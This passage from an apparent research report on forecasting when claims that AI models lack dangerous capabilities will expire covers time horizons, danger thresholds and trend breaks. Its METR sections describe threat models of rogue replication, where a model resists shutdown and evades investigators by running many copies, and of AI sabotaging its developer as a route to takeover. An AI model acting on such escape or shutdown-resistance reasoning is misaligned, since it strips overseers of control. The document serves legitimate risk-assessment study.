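| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench assume the best setup, and the date for RE-Bench assumes limited elicitation.

The 87% forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was somewhat high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in December. The error of about six points is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. The forecast may have been too high because the fitted curve rises towards 100%, which no model can reach if some of the tasks are faulty. The developers' scores don't test the 54% forecast, which was for an agent limited to 50 messages and 2 million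 tokens.

Elicitation greatly affected the forecast dates. With the simple agent, the forecast for 90% on SWE-Bench Verified was January 2028, 22 months later than with the best setup. By this method, a developer that tested only with a simple agent would have set its expiry date almost two years too late. On Cybench the difference was six months, probably because few people had tried to improve elicitation on it.

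The interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, so nearly any outcome would be consistent with it. A developer following the rule of acting on an early percentile would have had to take August 2025 as its expiry date, only six months after the forecast came out.

### From a few hundred prompts to a million

Evaluators also extrapolate when they test a single model, from a small test to large-scale use. They may try a thousand prompts, while users of a released model send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst response at that scale from a small test.

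They estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if p is tiny. This gives more information than recording whether one response was harmful. They then look at how fast p rises among the most dangerous prompts in the test. In their data, −log p for the most dangerous prompt falls as a power law in the number of prompts.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a hundred works one time in a million, and the most dangerous in a thousand works one time in a thousand. If p is the probability that a prompt works, the tenfold increase in prompts has halved −log p. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will work about 3% of the time and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test of a thousand prompts with one response each would probably have found nothing.

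Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 90,000 prompts. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability, which is still a wide margin for a safety claim. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

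The fit uses only the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, so it depends heavily on which prompts the evaluators chose. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but an attacker who learns from failed attempts will soon write prompts unlike them. For an inability claim, the method can reveal knowledge that a model rarely expresses, but not what the model would learn from more training.

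### How often the fits fail

Successful predictions may make scaling look more predictable than it is if researchers choose tasks that scale well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

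The result for a task also depended on the experimental setup. Of ten tasks that appeared in two studies, three followed clearly different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which had used different models and a different number of answer choices. Changing the text on which researchers measured loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

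The 39% figure comes from one set of small models and mostly older benchmarks, so it isn't the probability that a forecast about a leading model will fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho also acknowledge that better techniques could make these predictions more reliable. Their result is compatible with the successes of Ruan's and Apollo's methods, which use measures that combine many tasks or many people's judgements. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work that could predict the combined score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on individual tasks. An inability claim is about a specific capability, so its expiry is harder to predict than a combined score.

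In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues still described scaling laws for downstream task performance as unreliable in October 2026. They note, however, that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a larger model from a smaller one trained on the same data. If it changes the data for its next generation, it can no longer rely on this pattern.

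### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Most of these methods were designed for models that got nearly all their ability from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate of 6ND operations covers only that stage. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and users can pay for more computation while the model works on a task, but N and D include neither.

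Two models can therefore have the same pre-training compute and the same loss but very different capabilities. In AISI's cyber tests, a higher token limit alone made the best models' time horizon about seven times as long. A forecast from pre-training compute would have been the same for both limits.

Pimpale and colleagues anticipated this problem. They had fitted almost all their predictions to models from before the change, and Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, warns that even the forecasts for the best setups could be too conservative. The SWE-Bench Verified result was below the forecast, but models already score 80% on that benchmark, which leaves little room for faster progress to appear in the scores.

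Forecasting from release dates partly solves the problem, because a trend over time includes gains from every source. But it includes them only after models with those gains have been released, so the first reasoning models would still have surprised a forecaster who relied on dates. A developer can do better for its own models by measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning and with the token budget, and including both in its forecast. If it relies on pre-training compute alone to forecast scores and schedule the next round of tests, it will tend to set the expiry date too late.

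## Tying a test score to a danger threshold

A trend gives an expiry date only once the developer has decided which test score counts as dangerous. They have to derive that score from a description of the harm, and an error in the score can shift the date by a year or more.

### From a threat to a score

The developer starts with a threat scenario. The scenario resembles the risk models in the cyber template, but the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to also include the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Meta's first cyber threshold, for example, concerns a model that breaks into a company's network from start to finish without human help, even though the company follows best practices such as keeping all its software patched.

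The developer then looks for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers without AI usually get stuck. Finding an unknown flaw in patched software is a bottleneck, and nearly every company in the Forum treats that skill as a major marker of a danger threshold. Writing a convincing email to an employee probably isn't one, since many criminals can already do it.

For each bottleneck, the developer chooses proxy tasks and a threshold score. It can base the threshold on human performance, as the template does for its pass marks. If specialists need about 40 hours to find such a flaw, the threshold could be a 40-hour time horizon on similar tasks. The developer must also choose a success rate that suits the attack.

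The score can measure something other than the threat. The Forum mentions SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, as a benchmark that developers might map to a cyber threat, but fixing a bug is a different skill from exploiting one. The best models also already scored about 80% in late 2025, so the test has little room left to show progress towards a threshold.

Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a result crosses a threshold. The Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what security "best practice" means. AISI's Zero Energy network is fairly close to Meta's description, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs. Whether such a result crosses Meta's threshold depends on whether a small network with no security team counts as a well-protected company.

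### What a wrong threshold costs

Suppose the true threshold is k times the one the developer chose. Putting kH* into the formula for the crossing date gives:

t₀ + d · log₂(kH*/H₀) = t* + d · log₂(k)

The date is therefore wrong by d·log₂(k), however far away the threshold is. If the true threshold is lower than the chosen one, k is less than 1, so the logarithm is negative and the claim expires earlier than the developer thinks.

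| True threshold compared with the chosen one | Change in the date, doubling time 3.6 months | Change in the date, doubling time 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.6 months earlier | 7 months earlier |
| Twice | 3.6 months later | 7 months later |
| 4 times | 7.2 months later | 14 months later |
| 10 times | 12 months later | 23 months later |

Faster progress makes a given mistake cost fewer months. It also leaves the developer fewer months in which to discover the mistake.

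### METR's case for 20 hours

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can use a time horizon, measured in hours, to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. The threats it considered were a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers and what METR calls rogue replication, in which a model keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. METR argued that a model at its upper bound, a 50% horizon of 20 hours, probably still couldn't cause either.

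A model at that level would fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, or around five hours. The model would then fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

METR argues that AI can speed up research tenfold only if people can leave most of its work unchecked. It estimates that, at least in some areas, reviewing and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. In those areas, reviewing all the code this way would keep the speed-up below tenfold even if the AI wrote it instantly.

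Failures limit the speed-up in a similar way. If the AI fails a fifth of its tasks and a researcher has to redo them from scratch, the researcher still spends a fifth of the original time, so the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold. Automatic checks and second attempts would raise this maximum only by a limited amount, because a model that fails one of METR's tasks tends to fail it again.

METR's other premise is that tests overstate what models can do in the real world. Earlier agents solved difficult hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's study of early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers gained little or no speed from AI, although models then had horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated its test results as a rough upper bound on real ability. This evidence comes from particular models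 and tools, so the gap may be different for later ones.

The reliability premise is weaker for rogue replication. METR points out that the model would have to evade police and fraud investigators, which requires complex operations with few mistakes. But a model can run as many copies. If each of 500 copies had an independent 1% chance of establishing itself, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. The true figure would be lower, because real copies would share weaknesses and early failures would alert investigators. Even so, a model could pose this threat with a success rate per copy far below 50%.

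The expiry date also depends on how the threat is defined. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research at a doubling of the pace of capability progress, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's tenfold figure refers to the speed of researchers, while Anthropic's twofold figure refers to overall progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. If Cotra is right, an inability claim based on Anthropic's definition is already false, but one based on METR's could still be true.

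### Horizons in the companies' own work

OpenAI and Google have since published data on how well AI does the companies' own research work. These data are directly relevant to METR's premise that tests overstate AI's real ability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes where coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers a September report from OpenAI, reports that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

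Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with estimates for the same models based on METR's trend. At 80% success, the trend-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

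If a danger threshold refers to messy real work, a developer that compares it with test horizons will set the expiry date too early. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap between test and real-work horizons makes the date about 18 months too early, and a 41-fold gap makes it about 19 months too early.

But the developer cannot just add 18 months to every forecast, because the two horizons may grow at different speeds. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR-based extrapolation, so the gap widened. Suppose the threshold is 20 hours of real work at 80% success and the internal horizon is 12 minutes. The internal horizon then has to grow a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. That takes 24 months if it doubles every 3.6 months and 47 months if it doubles every seven.

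The gap could also narrow quickly. If agents fail partly because they lack access to internal tools or knowledge that nobody has written down, a company can lengthen their horizon by supplying what is missing, without training a better model. Four months of data is also very little for estimating a pace, since a 3.6-month doubling time means only about one doubling in that period.

Naam's critics have raised three objections, one of which concerns the measure. Naam's trend-based figures are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than METR measurements, so any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios. Using the best available model for the comparison instead of the same model also raises the ratios about fourfold, which is two doublings or roughly seven months.

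Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to make up a factor of 33, and its best public model only roughly ties OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index.

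The last objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length. This could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, and 15% of tasks are impossible at any length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. That requires odds of 16 to 1 on those tasks instead of 4 to 1, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Its 50% horizon falls by only about 30%. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

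OpenAI's figures fit this pattern but don't prove it. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, which is more than ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only about five times its 80% horizon. The gap between tests and internal work is therefore probably much smaller at 50% success than the factor of 33.

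The internal data are the better guide for a threshold about research acceleration because they come from the work the threat concerns. Many cyberattacks are closer to METR's tasks, since the attacker can check the result automatically and try again. A developer that applied the 18 months to a claim about cyberattacks could be relying on a gap that doesn't exist for them.

### Whether METR's hours mean anything

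In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart supports no meaningful conclusions about AI's abilities. Witkin is criticizing the original version of the chart, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) presented in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Part of the criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. Computers score them, no other agents interfere, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes little unless the model acts on it. METR itself rated the tasks on 16 "messiness factors", and no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

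The human times are a more basic problem for a threshold in hours. METR had 286 successful human attempts for the 97 tasks in its main collection, or about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. On short tasks, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders.

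A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or roughly 8 to 15 months at the current pace. If METR's outsiders supply the times for both the model's horizon and the dangerous task, the factor appears in both H₀ and H* and cancels out. But if the developer bases the threshold on how long specialists take in their usual work, the factor doesn't cancel, and the estimated expiry date is too early.

Witkin argues that errors in the human times could change the doubling time, which defenders of the chart often deny. Witkin's reason is that the errors may differ between tasks. About a third of the tasks in the full collection have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Specialists may also save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case METR has overestimated the rate of progress.

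Suppose METR's times are accurate for one-minute tasks, but a specialist would need only 4 hours for its 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Ten doublings on METR's scale would then be about eight real doublings, and a 3.6-month doubling time would become 4.5 months. ErnestScribbler suspected an error in the opposite direction, and the public data are not enough to settle the question.

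Witkin also objects that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis added that uncertainty, but doing so cannot correct for a biased choice of people to time.

In the comments on Witkin's essay, one reader argued that the chart clearly contains some information and asked for predictions that METR or another group could test. Another wrote that the straight line on a logarithmic scale is the interesting part and that the exact values hardly matter. This second argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI is improving exponentially, but a poor one of an expiry date, because the date depends on the exact values of H₀ and H*.

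### Scales without equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Better timings would not solve this problem. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a student who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not necessarily 50% better at maths than one who scores 4.

Lewis argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness. Its statistical method assumes a particular S-shaped relation between capability and benchmark scores. Other curves can fit the data equally well but would give different distances between models.

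The apparent size of a gain in time horizon depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. That increase of about seven hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only a little more than one doubling.

Signs of acceleration are therefore hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's trend sped up by 40% that October. Lewis suggests that both changes may partly reflect researchers' efforts to design and choose tests that distinguish between current models. If so, the second result supports the first less than it seems to.

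Forecasters can still estimate an expiry date without equal units. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher benchmark score is usually the better one, and that ordering is enough to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The units matter when forecasters extend the trend. Suppose the best horizon rises from 2 to 4 to 8 hours at four-month intervals. A forecaster who expects it to double again predicts 16 hours in four months, while one who expects it to grow by four hours every four months predicts 16 hours in eight months.

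An exponential curve fitted METR's past data much better than a straight line in hours, which favours the earlier date. This is a reason to trust extrapolating the exponential for as long as the pattern lasts, even if a doubling doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability.

Lewis's argument undermines safety margins that assume every doubling takes the same amount of improvement, since some take much less than others, as Nguyen and Fithian found for short tasks. A developer should therefore check what distinguishes models near its own threshold before deciding how many doublings of margin it needs.

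### Precursor capabilities

A developer that cannot measure the dangerous capability well can test for a precursor capability instead. For a cyberattack, the precursor might be completing the first half of its steps. As long as models fail the precursor test, the developer infers that they cannot do the whole attack.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind this kind of inference. The precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous capability and appear before it, leaving people enough time to respond.

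A capability is not necessary for a harm if a model can cause that harm another way. METR treats tenfold research acceleration and rogue replication as precursors to AI taking control from people, and concludes that the risk of a takeover is low while models can do neither. But it warns that a model could sabotage its developer or other institutions without either capability, in which case the absence of both would be falsely reassuring.

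Models can also acquire skills in a different order from people. A person who can solve hard programming problems can usually organise a simple party, but METR's agents solved the problems and failed to organise the party. A developer that chooses a precursor because people learn it first may therefore find that models learn it after the dangerous capability. Even a skill that the dangerous capability requires gives no warning if a model gains both in the same training run.

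If the precursor appears at a horizon of H_p, the lead time is:

d · log₂(H*/H_p)

Suppose the precursor appears at 5 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, three doublings later. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, the lead time is 21 months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is less than 11 months. A developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards and has a two-month internal lead would then have less than three months to run the test and notice the result. It should recalculate the lead time whenever the estimated pace changes, and choose an easier precursor if too little time remains.

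### Why biology has no comparable trend

Biology lacks a public trend like the ones for software and cyberattacks, partly because models reach top scores on its knowledge tests long before anyone can say that they are dangerous. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (August 2025) reported that the model's expert-level biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". xAI called this its area of highest concern, but judged that its models generally posed a low risk of enabling malicious use.

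These judgements are compatible if lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, such as keeping cells alive or recognising why an experiment failed. A model that beats experts on written questions may or may not be able to teach those skills. Once models exceed the experts, further gains on the same questions provide little evidence about whether they can.

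Testing laboratory skill directly is slow. Evaluators have to recruit novices, give some of them access to the model, and compare the groups over weeks of work with harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. Newer models may be available before the results arrive. Evaluators can run a software test on dozens of old and new models, but they cannot repeat a laboratory trial often enough to fit a trend.

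Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty in biology. An experiment may take three weeks because cells grow slowly, but the wait doesn't make it harder for an AI to give advice. A time horizon would have to count only the hours of skilled work. Even then, a written plan would not show whether a novice could carry it out.

Google DeepMind built the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios for its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the resulting harm estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve priority.

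Forecasts in biology therefore depend more on expert judgement, including estimates of when models will match virologists. If a model already beats experts on the available tests, its developer cannot use those tests to calculate when the claim will expire. The developer needs evidence that a bottleneck the tests don't measure still remains, or it has to stop arguing that the model is incapable and show that its safeguards work.

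## When trends bend or break

A forecaster who calculates an expiry date from a doubling time assumes the pace will stay the same until models reach the threshold. But progress sped up in 2024, and METR concluded in November 2026 that it had probably sped up again at Anthropic. A trend break, which is a departure from the fitted trend too large for measurement error to explain, can make an expiry date wrong by many months even if the starting horizon and the threshold are correct.

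### The choice of curve

The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Forecasters can also fit other shapes:

- On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, ten doublings take 23 months instead of 36, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.
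- A piecewise curve consists of straight lines with different slopes, sometimes with a jump between them.
- On a curve that levels off, doublings take longer and longer until the horizon reaches a ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an infinite horizon means only that an AI can complete tasks of any length, not that it is arbitrarily capable. METR considers this a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but has little data on how sharply it will accelerate.

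*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, argues that time horizons are already growing faster than exponentially if models are measured relative to people. METR requires the same success rate at every task length, even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. The post accepts that horizons on METR's scale probably grow exponentially. That scale is more useful for forecasting an expiry date, because a danger threshold is usually a fixed level of ability.

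METR prefers the exponential curve because it fits past data better, and rejects a curve that levels off because growth has shown no sign of slowing. METR explains that the early part of a curve that levels off looks exponential, so small changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling a lot.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how much the data favour any one shape. Moss estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, using the data from Time Horizon 1.1. Ability could follow a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but they led to very different forecasts for a 50% horizon:

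| Curve for ability | Date of a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Date of a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

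The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. Choosing among the other three curves moves the nearer date by up to 10 months and the farther one by up to 31 months. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

Moss also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. In the power-law model, the data ruled out growth slower than exponential, which is some evidence against a slowdown up to the end of 2025.

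METR staff disputed another of Moss's results, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

Epoch AI compared eight curves with a stricter test. It fitted each curve to older models, predicted how models released in the following months would perform, then added one more model and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's own index and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

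These results are compatible because Moss's main dataset starts roughly at the 2024 bend, and a single straight line can fit the models released after a bend even if it fits the whole history badly.

### How long two paces look the same

A forecaster needs time to notice that the pace has changed. After t months, a trend with a four-month doubling time has doubled t/4 times and one with a seven-month doubling time t/7 times. The gap between them, in doublings, is:

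t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28

Suppose each measurement has a 95% interval of one doubling (a factor of two) either way. If the starting horizon is known exactly, a later measurement that matches one trend rules out the other once the two trends are more than one doubling apart, which takes 9.3 months. If the starting horizon is equally uncertain, the combined error is √2 doublings and the wait is 13.2 months. By then the horizon has grown by a factor of 3.7 on the slower trend and 9.8 on the faster one.

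More measurements help less than one might expect, because those in the middle of the period provide little information about the slope. With a new model every two months and independent errors, the forecaster still needs seven models over 12 months.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted both trends because it came out only about three and a half months after GPT-5. By then, the two trends' projections differed by only about 30%, far less than the error in the model's measured horizon.

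The wait is risky if the threshold is close. A threshold four doublings away is 28 months off at the slower pace and 16 months off at the faster one. A developer that waited 13 months to find out which pace was right might have only three months left.

### What changes the pace

The best-documented break came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found a one-off jump in capability, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Epoch can't separate the causes, because developers also increased run-time compute and used much more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

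Part of the long-term trend comes from larger training runs. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker observe that training compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that spending on compute also drives better algorithms, and derive that time horizons must grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months instead.

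Applied to OpenAI's own projection of its compute, the model predicts long delays in some cases. A one-month horizon at 80% success comes seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The experimental evidence for the model is limited, and its assumptions rule out progress that accelerates through software alone, so the forecast applies only if AI does not take over much of the research.

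The effect of new algorithms is harder to measure. The effect of one, reasoning training, is visible in the trend, but estimates of how quickly algorithms improve in general differ by a factor of ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Nobody has a method for predicting when the next large advance will come.

AI can also speed up AI research. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of this research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now a working week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its staff produced eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools became widely used. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that even so, standard economic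 models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More output per researcher does not show that models improve faster, so METR looked for a change in the models' scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark results, training compute and headcount, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not test the unreleased models.

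The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that its scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores. To detect acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. An index that rises by 15 points in one year and 29 in the next has a slope ratio of about 1.9.

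That was METR's main result, which used October 2025 as the dividing date and had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed.

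The interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fitted about equally well. When METR included every developer's models in the fit, the ratio for Anthropic fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

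Most of the team still settled on a factor of about two, and only for well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

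Outsiders can check very little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the slope ratio, but it alone would support anything from almost no acceleration to a tripling. They have to trust METR's judgement for the factor of two and for AI's share of the acceleration.

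### Other explanations

nostalgebraist, a blogger on LessWrong, offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024. The industry's pace doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models improved faster, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company therefore had one break of about the same size, and Anthropic's could be the delayed effect of large-scale reasoning training. In that case the new pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did, and there is no reason to expect it to double again.

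This explanation fits the public scores and METR's view of late 2025. It conflicts with the 80% estimate for October 2026, but most of the evidence that could show which is right is redacted.

Anthropic's scores could also combine a jump with a smaller change in pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

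A further disagreement concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute in the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute rises in step with labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute for them, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute, so the argument depends on what a company would have reason to do.

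### The index slope as a warning sign

Anthropic also uses the pace of progress to decide when its models may have become dangerous. Its policy threshold is a doubling of that pace, measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The slope of AECI is useful evidence because AECI includes models that Anthropic has not released. A steeper slope is also a reason to shorten every trend-based expiry date for the company's next models. If Anthropic had expected a model to reach a threshold in 28 months at the old pace, a slope ratio of 1.9 would shorten that to less than 15 months.

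The warning is hard to interpret when the ratio is close to two. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said that Anthropic might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

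METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The interval for the AECI slope ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a year of data cannot establish whether the true ratio is above or below two. Comparing against Anthropic's relatively slow period before late 2025 also makes the acceleration look larger than it would against the policy's "fastest sustained rate". To get a usable warning, a developer should respond when a ratio of two becomes plausible, just as it should act on an early percentile of an expiry date.

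Extrapolating a trend gives no warning of a sudden jump in capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. They think the most relevant leading indicator is how much AI accelerates AI research, but they expect companies to be reluctant to share this information with competitors.

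### Slower growth or further acceleration

There are good reasons to expect slower growth. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute, which is limited by money, chips and power. Developers could also slow down deliberately. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so on 12 September. METR was examining the company's faster progress at the time.

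The case for further acceleration is that better models help researchers build the next models faster. Cotra estimates that if Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, its algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Experiments also need compute, so researchers' labour must have become roughly four to nine times as productive to achieve that. Cotra's rough estimate rises to ten times because faster researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner.

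In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about a factor of twelve, though METR treats these answers as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The same calculation also gives a reason for doubt, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace as ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up further only if that contribution grows faster than this. Tadepalli models the question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holding compute and the number of human researchers fixed. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the research labour that AI supplies and the most research that people and AI could do together if AI labour were unlimited.

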